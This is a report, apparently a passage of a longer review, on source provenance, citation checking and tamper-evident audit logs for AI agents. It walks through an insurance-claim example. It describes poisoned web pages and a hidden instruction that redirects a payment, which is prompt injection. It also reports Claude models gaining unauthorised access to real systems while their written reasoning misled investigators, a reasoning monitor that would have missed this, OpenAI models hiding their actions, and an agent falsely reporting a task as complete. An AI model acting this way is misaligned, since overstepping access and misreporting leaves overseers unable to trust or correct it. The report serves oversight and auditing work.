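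That is enough for a reader who wants to verify one statement, but not for an overseer who has found an error. Suppose the agent writes "March 2024" and the report gives March 2023. Comparing the two exposes the mistake but not its cause. If the wrong date came from the request, the insurer should correct its claim form. If it came from the web page, the insurer should block the page and review other claims for which the agent read it. If it came from the model's training, neither remedy would help.

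Checking support can also miss a poisoned source. Suppose someone has planted a recommendation for an expensive repair firm on the web page. The agent chooses that firm and cites the policy terms, which allow any licensed firm. The citation is correct, and nothing in the answer points to the web page. Faizan and Alharthi warn that an attacker could shape a conclusion this way even if every document is authentic and every citation leads to a passage the agent received. The attacker only has to influence which pages the agent retrieves. The paper doesn't demonstrate such an attack, but its reasoning is sound, because checks on documents and citations don't show whether an uncited page influenced the answer.

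A planted page can even do harm through true statements. It might lead the agent to mention the storm but leave out the engineer's remarks about old, worn tiles. A source would support every sentence in the agent's summary, but the manager would still approve a payment based on a misleading account of the roof.

If an insurer keeps snapshots of the sources, it can deal with these cases when something goes wrong by removing or changing the suspicious page and running the agent again. It doesn't need to test influence for every sentence. For routine claims, it can rely on checking whether the source supports the claim, provided that somebody opens the report.

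## Failures in use and whether readers check sources

In most of the experiments so far, researchers or judge models opened the sources because the test required it. People who use AI at work may not open them, so a bad citation can spread widely. Journalists, judges and scientists have documented many such cases.

### News answers graded by journalists

*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 report from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), describes one of the largest audits of AI products in everyday use. The EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the audit with the BBC. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They took the questions from searches their audiences had made, such as "How did the recent LA fires start?"

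The broadcasters had 271 of their journalists grade 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each. For sourcing, the journalists judged whether the sources an assistant gave supported its claims. Giving no direct link to any source counted as a significant fault.

| Assistant | Significant sourcing fault | Significant fault of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 15% | 30% |
| Copilot | 15% | 37% |
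| ChatGPT | 24% | 36% |
| Gemini | 72% | 76% |
| All four | 31% | 45% |

Sourcing problems were the most common, ahead of accuracy problems, at 20%. Gemini accounted for more than half of the sourcing problems, while the other three assistants averaged 18%. Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its answers and made wrong or unverifiable claims about its sources in 54%. One answer repeatedly credited CBC News, the Canadian broadcaster, although none of its five listed sources came from CBC.

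The other assistants had subtler faults. When asked about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but cited only three in its text. One of the six it didn't cite was a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. Journalists at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that make an answer look researched but don't support its claims.

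In another answer, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that the broadcaster said he had not. The agent in the storm-damage case would make the same mistake if it wrote that the roof was "last inspected" in March 2024 only because it had found no later report.

Unlike in everyday use, each question in the test began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have encouraged Gemini to credit broadcasters falsely. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. They reviewed every significant fault that their journalists reported, but such a review is better at removing false alarms than at finding faults the journalists missed.

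Audits like this one go out of date quickly. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant fault had fallen from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. By the time the EBU published its report, OpenAI had replaced the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Yet Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still repeated the October 2025 figures in July 2026. No later international round appears to be public.

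In a newer test, NPR (the American public radio network) and NewsGuard (a company that rates news sites) asked chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, according to *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026). These results are better than the earlier ones, but they don't show whether the chatbots cited sources correctly, because an assistant can debunk a false story and still link to a page that doesn't support its answer.

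### More accurate answers with weaker links

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, seem to have become more accurate while their links became less useful. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI company, to test them with 4,326 searches whose answers were already known. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article, reports that 85% of the summaries were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved to a newer model. Over that period, the share of correct summaries whose links didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56%.

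In one example, the summary gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in May 1986. Of the three linked pages, one didn't mention the opening, one was inexact, and the Wikipedia page gave both years, so a reader who opened all three still couldn't have settled the date.

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), Oumi's own account, shows that the rise from 37% to 56% is based on only 158 searches for which Oumi could compare both versions. Those percentages are shares of all 158 summaries; among only the correct ones, the rise was from about 42% to 60%. A change of that size is unlikely to be chance, but these searches happened to have readable links and may not represent the rest.

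In the larger February sample of 1,609 summaries, 39% were correct and had support for every claim. This test is strict because one unsupported detail fails a whole summary. When Oumi counted claims individually, 67% had support. An AI judge made these decisions using only the lines that Google's links pointed to, so it would have missed support elsewhere on the page. People checked its verdicts on only 25 accurate summaries.

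Google objected that the questions didn't resemble real searches and that some of the answers in the test were wrong. Wrong answers in the test would distort the accuracy figures, but not the comparison between a summary and the pages it links to. An insurer should therefore measure how often its agent is correct separately from how often the cited sources support what it says. If the agent gets more inspection dates correct after an update, that doesn't mean its citations have improved.

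### How invented cases enter a database

In law, a false citation can be easy to prove because a case either exists or doesn't. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, collects court decisions about such citations and other AI-generated material in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. According to the software company Vaquill, it listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. A copy of Charlotin's page from April listed 1,352 cases.

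The database normally includes a case only if a court has found, or at least implied, that someone relied on invented material. Charlotin makes some exceptions for decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and describes this as a judgement call.

The number doesn't measure how often AI-assisted filings contain invented cases, because nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted. The increase since April could mean that more people use AI in court, that judges check more often, or that more of their decisions reach Charlotin. The database also leaves out invented cases that nobody noticed. Most of its decisions involve people representing themselves rather than lawyers, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

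Counts of British cases depend heavily on which cases are included. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) lists 100 cases for the whole United Kingdom, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

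Sometimes no one can tell afterwards whether AI was responsible for an error. In *State v. Smith*, decided in December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two non-existent cases in a lawyer's brief. The lawyer admitted checking too little and couldn't explain where the cases had come from, but denied using generative AI to write that section. The court removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the lawyer for possible discipline without determining where the citations had come from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) found that a different tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, had nevertheless listed *State v. Smith* as an AI incident. The tracker's summary accurately reported the lawyer's denial, but the entry in its AI system column was "generative artificial intelligence".

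The court could check whether the two cases existed by looking them up, but to learn where they came from, it would have needed a record of how the lawyer wrote the brief.

### One brief from draft to sanction

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two New York lawyers in June 2023. Their client, Roberto Mata, said a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. The airline asked the judge to dismiss the claim because Mata had sued too late. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, wrote the response with help from ChatGPT. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed it because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court.

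| Date in 2023 | What happened | What someone could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| February | Schwartz asks ChatGPT for cases that support Mata and puts them in the draft | Schwartz could have looked up each case in a legal database |
| 1 March | LoDuca signs and files the brief | LoDuca could have asked to read the cases |
| 15 March | The airline's lawyers report that they can't find most of them | Both lawyers could have searched again and withdrawn the brief |
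| 11 April | The judge orders LoDuca to file copies | The lawyers could have requested copies from the courts that supposedly decided the cases |
| 25 April | LoDuca files excerpts that ChatGPT had written | LoDuca could have compared their docket numbers with court records |
| 4 May | The judge, after an inquiry to the appeals court named in one excerpt, orders LoDuca to explain | The appeals court's clerk had confirmed that no such case existed |
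| 22 June | The judge fines the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 | |

Schwartz tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was. This answer had no value as evidence because it came from the same process as the citation. The excerpts looked like copies of the missing sources, but they had the same defect because ChatGPT had written them too. The checks that worked used records ChatGPT had no part in making. The airline's lawyers searched for the published cases, and the clerk consulted the appeals court's own files.

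The judge didn't object to the use of AI as such. He wrote in his decision that matters would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem soon after 15 March. Similarly, an insurer that learns of a wrong inspection date can correct an honest mistake fairly easily until somebody defends the date with a document the agent produced for that purpose.

The penalties and publicity haven't stopped lawyers from citing invented cases. In 2026, a federal judge barred a California lawyer from an insurance case in Massachusetts for relying on fictitious citations in three filings, and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited an invented case to the High Court. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian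 report that the reference came from an AI answer during a web search. If so, the prosecutor may not have meant to use an AI tool.

Specialist tools reduce the problem but don't remove it. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that put the error rate of legal research tools with retrieval at 17% to 33%. It also describes a new court rule that requires filers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. A lawyer could comply and still cite a real case that doesn't support the argument.

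### Invented references in scientific papers

Unlike court filings, scientific papers have a known total, so researchers can check every reference in a large collection and calculate a rate. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares two such studies, each covering about 2.5 million papers.

Topaz and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that 2,810 biomedical papers contained 4,046 fabricated references. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026.

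The other study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), covers preprint servers as well as published biomedical papers. It estimates that about 147,000 invented references appeared in 2025, about 36 times as many as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. The studies cover different fields and use different methods. Topaz and colleagues counted the fabrications they identified, while *LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimated a total. Anyone who quotes either number should say whether it is a count or an estimate. But both studies found a steep rise, which is harder to explain by the difference in method.

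*LLM hallucinations in the wild* also links the rise to AI. Fields in which researchers appeared to use language models more for writing had higher rates of invented references. The correlation was moderate, at 0.44, which leaves about four fifths of the variation between fields unexplained. Papers whose wording looked more like AI output also had higher rates. Papers by single authors and small teams did too, perhaps because fewer people read the reference list before submission.

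Smaller studies show that experts miss these references in their own subject. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined every paper from 2024 and 2025 at three leading conferences on language processing, the field that studies language models. Nearly 300 papers had passed a selection process despite containing at least one invented reference, and half of those papers were from a single conference in late 2025.

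*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined references in computing education research. Software flagged 464 references as possibly fabricated, but a cautious manual check confirmed only 30, in 14 papers. An overseer who relied on the software alone would have made about 15 accusations for every fabrication the researchers could confirm. At one annual conference, the number of confirmed fabrications rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Those 17 came from seven publications, so a few careless authors can change the total considerably.

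All of these studies test only whether a reference exists. An author who cites a real paper but misstates its contents would pass, and Jeong's audit of biomedical agents suggests that this error is more common than citing a paper that doesn't exist.

### An agent's stated beliefs tested against its log

Investigators seldom know how a court filing or paper was written, but when an agent causes harm, they may have a full log and the agent's own explanation of what it was doing. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents shows how misleading such an explanation can be. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

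The investigators first had to find the incidents. In July, Anthropic reported three after reviewing 141,006 runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. That review missed a group of runs that had also been connected, and staff found a fourth incident in August while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluation group. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and a Claude model read those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The transcripts of the fourth incident already existed during the first review, but the company had set the scope of that review too narrowly to include them.

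Anthropic also had to withdraw part of its July explanation. It had written that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It based this on the models' written reasoning, in which they often called the internet a simulation. In September, the company concluded that it shouldn't have used what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed.

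To check the reasoning of one model, Claude Mythos 5, against the tool replies in its log, the investigators showed each reply by itself to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the replies came from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly described only about 1% that way. So the model could recognise evidence that the systems were real, but it read the same evidence differently in the middle of its task.

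Then they edited what the model had just seen at points in the log and reran it from there, much as an insurer might change the date in the engineer's report. At one decision point, when the signs of a real network were made stronger, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. It went ahead in about 45% of reruns either way. If its belief about whether the target was real had been driving its decision, it should have gone ahead less often. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet reliably stopped the model from continuing by the same route.

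Nobody yet knows whether the model believed what it wrote. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when a question was described as private, compared with 13% otherwise, and measurements of its internal activity weakly suggested that it was less sure than it sounded. Anthropic found no sign that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, and no single cause in its training. The methods were also limited because AI graders classified most of the output, another model invented the tool replies in longer reruns, and the model could see its earlier behaviour from the start of each rerun.

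Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own records about its own product. Anthropic has agreed to an investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, that gives outsiders access to transcripts and staff. The affected organisations' server logs would be a more independent check on what the models did. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to hide their actions, whereas OpenAI's models did try to hide theirs in the Hugging Face incident.

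The assessment gives overseers a reason to store tool replies in full. Without them, the investigators would have had only the model's reasoning, and that reasoning can mislead. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

### What readers do with a citation

Most readers of an AI answer have no log, so they can check only the citations. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports an experiment on whether readers check them. Participants read a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations and rated how much they trusted each answer. The citations were either relevant or random. The software recorded whether participants moved the mouse to a citation to check it.

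Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. When they checked random citations, the average rating was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations. The difference isn't statistically significant. With only 193 checked answers, the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of about 0.6 points to a rise of about 0.2, so random citations are unlikely to have raised trust much when participants checked them.

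It is less clear why trust and checking are related. The researchers didn't decide who would check, so people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it. Some may also have lost trust because of what they found. Probably both happened. The first result matters more for an overseer because a citation can raise trust even if nobody checks it, so an agent that adds citations to everything will seem more dependable whether or not it is.

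Few people seem to check sources. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. This figure is self-reported and can't show how many of their answers these users check, since someone who opens one link a month could truthfully say yes.

Many readers may judge a citation by the publisher's name. Reeves's *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (2026) describes a survey that connects trust in AI answers with the publishers those answers cite. Relying on the name is sensible only if assistants credit publishers correctly, and the EBU's journalists found Gemini naming broadcasters that it didn't link to. Errors can also harm the publisher. In BBC research that the EBU cites, 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI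 summary of its work contained errors.

Shorter quotations made checking quicker for Guan's annotators. But checking was their task, so their times don't show whether an ordinary reader would start checking if it took only a few seconds. A neat quotation may also make people less careful, because it looks as if someone has already done the checking. Evidence on whether quotations make readers' verdicts more accurate is much harder to find than evidence on speed.

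The participants in these studies had little to lose. A manager who approves an $8,400 payment has more reason to open the engineer's report than a volunteer has to check a chatbot's answer. But people with more at stake don't always check either. LoDuca signed a brief without reading the cases it cited, and kept defending it after opposing counsel said they couldn't find them. A claims manager also has other claims waiting, and has less reason to check each time if the agent is usually right.

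The insurer can test whether its own managers check sources. Its software could record whether a manager opened the report before approving the draft, and for how long, but that would not show that the manager had read the right line. A better test is to put a few drafts with deliberately wrong dates into the queue, block any payment that depends on them, and count how many the managers catch. Because the insurer knows how many wrong drafts it added, it can calculate the share caught, which it could not do from a collection of court cases. It can also repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

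## Logging formats, prototypes and legal duties for agents

An insurer can learn whether its managers open the engineer's report only if its log can record that event. The insurer can draw on existing work to design the log. The web's main standards body has published a general model of provenance, researchers have built prototypes for agents, and several people have proposed formats. EU law will also require logs from some AI systems.

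### Entities, activities and agents

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV in 2013 as a common vocabulary for describing where things come from. It has three basic categories. An entity is a thing, such as a document or a sentence. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity and may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. In the storm-damage case, the AI agent, the manager and the insurer are all agents in PROV's sense.

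PROV links these with named relations. Three of them describe the sentence at event 6:

| PROV relation | In the storm-damage case |
|---|---|
| used | The drafting step used the engineer's report |
| wasGeneratedBy | The sentence came out of the drafting step |
| wasDerivedFrom | The sentence takes its content from the engineer's report |

The first two relations don't imply the third. The policy terms and the web page were also in the model's input when it drafted the sentence, so the log would link all three documents to the drafting step, although the date may have come from only one of them.

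PROV has no relation for showing that a source supports a claim. If a report gives a date as March 2023 and a model misreads it, the model's sentence still derives from the report, but the report contradicts it. Wang and colleagues therefore add relations for support and contradiction, which compare what two items state rather than record how they were produced.

### What 71 works on agent traces cover

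They started their survey with 15 well-known works, including PROV, and followed citations in both directions until nothing new qualified. They screened each candidate by title and abstract, then by full text. They kept works that recorded, linked or tested the intermediate steps of a run, or used those steps to restrict what an agent may do, as well as works that laid the foundations for this research. This left 71 works, 24 of them from 2026.

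The survey sorts nine relations into four families according to how somebody could establish them:

| Family | Relations | How to establish them |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Use, generate, update | Read the software's entries |
| Cause | Trigger, depend on | Usually, change or remove something and run the agent again |
| Content | Derive | Check whether one text is a reworking of another |
| Support | Support, contradict, invalidate | Compare the two texts and, for "invalidate", also check authority and dates |

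Influence belongs to the second family and support to the fourth. Wang and colleagues separate them by defining two views of a run. The full view contains every relation. The evidence view drops procedure and cause and keeps only the links that concern content and support. It shows a "candidate" link where content could have flowed from a source to a claim but nobody has judged whether the source supports the claim.

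The insurer could give a policyholder the evidence view as a readable account of which documents back the payment. An investigator who suspects the web page would need the full view, because two quite different runs can produce the same evidence view.

The survey reports three gaps. First, few systems combine detailed provenance with more than one use, such as verifying claims, finding faults, blocking dangerous actions and recovering from errors. This finding is tentative because the survey's comparison lists only each system's main use. Second, none of the 26 benchmarks and datasets in its catalogue tests the whole chain from source to outcome. A developer can therefore measure whether citations match their sources, or whether an agent resists planted instructions, but has no standard test of whether a log connects sources to outcomes.

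The third gap is the lack of protection against tampering in the works reached from the survey's 15 starting points. Some systems outside that set, such as NovaFabric, do have this protection.

### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder*, a prototype from September 2026, combines detailed entries with protection against tampering. It intercepts an agent's tool calls and writes one structured entry for each action, with eight fields. For the payment at event 8, they would contain the following:

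| Field | Content for the $8,400 payment |
|---|---|
| Intent | The payment the model proposed, with the account and amount |
| Policy evaluation | The automatic checks that ran, their verdicts and the version of the rules |
| Human approval | Who approved, when, and the prompt that person saw |
| Execution | The call the software actually sent to the payment tool |
| Effects | The tool's reply or error |
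| Context provenance | The sources the agent had received, with their hashes, and whether this was a live or a test system |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's software and its tools |
| Delegation provenance | Any other agent that requested the payment, and the authority it passed on |

The separate fields for intent and execution are useful because a fault between the model and the payment tool could change the amount.

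The context field lists only what the agent had received, so it records what the survey calls use but not dependence. The researchers want an investigator to be able to trace which retrieved content influenced each action, but the field does not show this.

The recorder omits the model's written reasoning by design. The researchers argue that reasoning varies between models and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a supplier's contract may forbid customers to log it. These are practical reasons, but the insurer would lose useful evidence.

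The prototype encrypts each entry's full content and stores it separately from a short record that holds its hash. It chains the records and combines each batch of 100 into one hash, which it joins to the previous batch's hash and publishes on a blockchain. Each entry has its own decryption key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys, check that the decrypted content matches the published hash, and learn nothing about the other 997. This works only while the insurer hands over keys one at a time. If a court orders it to surrender the key for a whole batch, the recipient can read every entry in that batch.

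Publishing the hash doesn't preserve the content. If the insurer loses the encrypted store and has no copy, the hash on the blockchain still proves that a log existed, but nobody can read the log.

### How its designers tested the recorder

The researchers generated artificial runs of up to 10,000 tool calls and recorded them with five versions of the software, each adding one layer to the last. They repeated this 30 times on a single computer. The results for the longest runs were as follows, with times in microseconds (millionths of a second):

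| Version | Typical time per event | Slowest 1% of events took at least | Storage per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 | 30.7 | 272 bytes |
| Eight fields | 6.0 | 10.0 | 476 bytes |
| With hash chain | 48.2 | 76.8 | 477 bytes |
| With batches | 48.8 | 4,068 | 512 bytes |
| Full system | 47.6 | 30,021 | 512 bytes |

The full system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event compared with a plain log. The paper describes the overhead as an extra 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those are the system's totals. Both delays are tiny compared with the time a web search or a bank transfer takes. Events that close a batch and sign the hash for publication are slower, at about 30 milliseconds.

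The storage figure is less informative because an average of 512 bytes is too small to hold a web page or an engineer's report. An insurer that keeps snapshots of its sources will pay mainly to store those snapshots.

To estimate the cost of publishing hashes, the researchers sent 100 transactions to a test version of Base, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum. At the prices they assumed, publishing the hashes for 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on such a network and $6,885 on Ethereum. An insurer's run has only eight events, so a batch of 100 would take about a dozen claims to fill. Closing a batch after every claim would cost roughly a quarter of a cent per claim on the cheaper network and leave less time for anyone to alter the entries before publication.

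The researchers also tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions. None of the changes were detectable from the plain log. The hash chain detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only changes to the last event because no later entry depended on it. The batches made those changes detectable too, but only the published hashes revealed a second, conflicting version of the log. These results follow from how the layers work, so they confirm that the software is correct but provide little evidence about real attackers. In particular, the hash chain detects nine out of ten changes only if the intruder doesn't recompute the later hashes.

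In a more instructive test, the researchers planted a failure in an artificial run and searched for the safety check involved. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the structured field returned only the correct entry. The researchers wrote both the failure and the searches, and a mature log system would do better than a plain text search. Still, an auditor with thousands of claims to check would save a great deal of time if the log recorded "policy check" as a field.

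The only real data came from five runs of a coding agent, 38 events in all. The researchers replayed them and found a similarly small delay. None of those events was a human approval or a hand-off to another agent, so the fields that matter most for the $8,400 payment remain untested on real runs. The researchers also didn't compare the blockchain with a simpler arrangement, such as an auditor who holds the checkpoints.

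An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry in the log. For future work, the researchers suggest running the software that handles tool calls inside a protected part of a processor, which lets outsiders verify exactly which program is running there. An auditor could then check that the insurer hadn't replaced the recording software with a version that skips entries.

### Documents that had authority over a decision

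Suppose the agent retrieves two sets of policy terms, one current and one that expired last year, and both would allow a payment of $8,400. The agent relies on the expired terms and cites them. The cited document exists, the agent received it, its text supports the payment and it influenced the decision. The payment is correct, but the insurer has justified it with a document that was no longer in force.

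Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, separates the documents an agent retrieves from those that govern its decision, meaning those that are in force, authoritative and applicable to the case. If C is the set of documents the agent cites as its authority and G is the set that governs, two conditions must hold:

- C ⊆ G: every document the agent cites governs the decision.
- G ⊆ C: the agent cites every governing document that the decision needs.

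Salas built a system called MATRIX, in which one model call selects the retrieved documents that apply and a second chooses the action. Software then links the decision to the selected documents. The first experiment compared MATRIX with plain retrieval on five invented workplace decisions, using 13 documents that included drafts, expired waivers and research notes. Both approaches used Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, with instructions to reject those three kinds of document. Salas ran each decision three times.

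| | Plain retrieval | MATRIX, only when the model flags a question of policy | MATRIX, every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Runs citing a document without authority | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Model calls in total | 30 | 36 | 41 |

A test of actions alone would have found no difference. All six bad citations came from the two decisions that no document governed: a harmless change of visual theme and an unresolved proposal about biometrics. The model should have cited no authority for either.

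The zero in the middle column somewhat overstates how well MATRIX performed. In the three runs about the visual theme, the model flagged no policy questions, so the system retrieved no documents that it could have miscited. When MATRIX checked every decision, it twice accepted an irrelevant exception as authority and accurately recorded that it had done so.

Other experiments concerned what happens after a decision. In an invented task of approving a new supplier, the agent claimed to have finished all six steps although one lacked the required evidence. Without MATRIX, the agent closed the task in all three runs, even after reviewing its own plan. MATRIX compared the evidence with a written definition of "done" and kept the task open. When a privacy rule changed midway, MATRIX used its record of which steps depended on the rule and repeated only three of the 18 steps across three runs. The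 comparison system had no such record and repeated all 18.

MATRIX can withhold a decision when a required type of document is missing. On Salas's own scenarios, it did so in all 12 runs with a missing document and in none of the 120 runs with a complete set. The most useful result is a failure in a later test, for which Salas had separate AI agents write and review 30 new sets of documents. MATRIX blocked all 23 incomplete sets, but it also blocked all seven complete ones, so a program that blocked everything would have scored the same. After a repair, it accepted only 3 of 20 complete sets in a further test.

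An insurer can therefore automate enforcement of a rule about documents more easily than it can write the rule. It can start with facts that need little judgement, logging each document's version, the dates it was in force and whether it was a draft. An auditor could then spot the expired policy terms without any expertise in roofing.

### Three proposed formats

Each of these systems has its own format, so an auditor who works for several insurers would need a different tool for each. Anyone who wants a shared format can propose one by submitting an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. An individual draft has no official standing, expires after six months unless its author renews it, and carries a notice that others should cite it only as work in progress. The first version of *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif,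 2026) gives its intended status as "Standards Track", but this is the author's hope, and the IETF's own page for the draft lists no intended status.

The August version of Sharif's draft can be compared with two others, Stone (2026), in *AIVS*, which lapsed in September, and Ruvalcaba (2026), in *NHE Reasoning-Audit Log*:

| | Sharif | Stone | Ruvalcaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments of a tool call | Hash only | Stored, with passwords and similar values removed | Hash, with storage optional |
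| Content of a tool's reply | Hash only | Stored, possibly cut short | Hash, with storage optional |
| Model's reasoning | Optional hash | No field | Hash and length, with storage optional |
| Model used | Optional | No field | Included, but may be empty |
| Who wrote the entry | Required if it wasn't the agent | No field | No field |
| What the hash chain covers | The whole entry | Seven fields, without arguments or replies | The whole entry, including the hash of its content |

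To protect personal data, Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log. For the payment, the log would contain the name of the payment tool and a hash of its arguments, but not the account or the $8,400. For event 3, it would contain only a hash of the engineer's report, so an overseer without a matching copy couldn't see what the agent read. The draft allows a separate store for the full data but doesn't require one.

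Stone's draft has the opposite fault. It stores the arguments and the replies, but computes each entry's hash from only the entry number, session, type of action, tool, cost, time and previous hash. Someone could change "March 2024" to "March 2023" in the stored report, or replace the account number in the payment, and the verification program would still report success. The digital signature doesn't help, because it covers only those hashes. The draft nevertheless claims that changing any field is detectable. Its sample software also cuts replies to 2,000 characters, so the inspection date might not be in the log.

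Ruvalcaba's draft lets the operator choose, for each entry, whether to keep the content, only its hash, or nothing. An auditor without access to the content can still confirm which model ran and how many bytes of reasoning came before an action, but these details are of little help in judging whether the action was justified. Ruvalcaba also suggests flagging important actions that follow unusually little reasoning, which might be a reasonable way to choose payments for review.

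The best ideas in Sharif's draft are about who writes a log entry and when. The draft requires high-risk systems to record the decision to allow a payment before the payment happens, and then to record the result separately. An entry written only afterwards can't show that any check took place first. The agent may write its own log only at the lowest levels of trust. At higher levels, a separate component, such as a gateway, should write it. Sharif argues that such a component has no incentive to omit anything. That is true of the software, but the insurer may own the gateway and have a reason to leave entries out.

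Other drafts would record more. Slides from a 2026 IETF meeting describe a format for messages, tool calls and reasoning as providing "cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior". A signature can't prove that a record matches what happened, for the same reason that aider's falsified logs all passed a hash-chain check. According to a separate individual draft on the IETF's site, an audit must link what the user intended, who delegated the task, what they authorised and what the agent did.

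### Which agent acted, and for whom

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) has gone further at the IETF. It describes how an agent can prove its identity and obtain permission using standards that companies already use for software and log-ins. An IETF working group has adopted the draft, which continues as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, not that it has approved it. Kasselman and colleagues work at Amazon Web Services, OpenAI, Okta and three other companies, so their draft has a better chance of wide use than one written by a single person.

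The working group is addressing identity, which the three logging drafts do not focus on. With reliable identity, the insurer could learn which agent made the payment and whose permission it used, but not what the agent had read. The two kinds of standard complement each other, because an entry that names the wrong actor can mislead its readers, as some of Horizon's did.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, explains why an overseer needs both. It describes one map of a run that shows who holds authority and passed it to whom, and another that shows where each piece of content came from and went. Suppose a hidden instruction on the web page makes the agent pay a different account. The first map shows nothing wrong, because the insurer did authorise the agent to make payments. The second shows that the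 account number came from the web page, which had no authority to choose it. Software has to check both maps before allowing the payment, and an auditor has to check both afterwards.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Sharif and Stone both present their formats as ways to comply with the EU AI Act. Under Article 12 of the Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to three purposes: identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, monitoring it once it is on the market, and letting the organisation that uses it monitor its operation.

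Only systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features have minimum requirements for what their logs contain. These logs must give the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the provider has to work out which events are relevant.

The rules on keeping logs are in Articles 19 and 26, although Sharif's draft places them in Article 12. Providers and the organisations that use their systems must each keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law requires. Six months may be too short for the storm-damage claim, because a policyholder could dispute the payment a year later. Sharif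 recommends 12 months.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date Sharif's draft still gives. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The 2027 date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and the 2028 date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. The list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not claims for damaged roofs, so the duties may never apply to the storm-damage agent.

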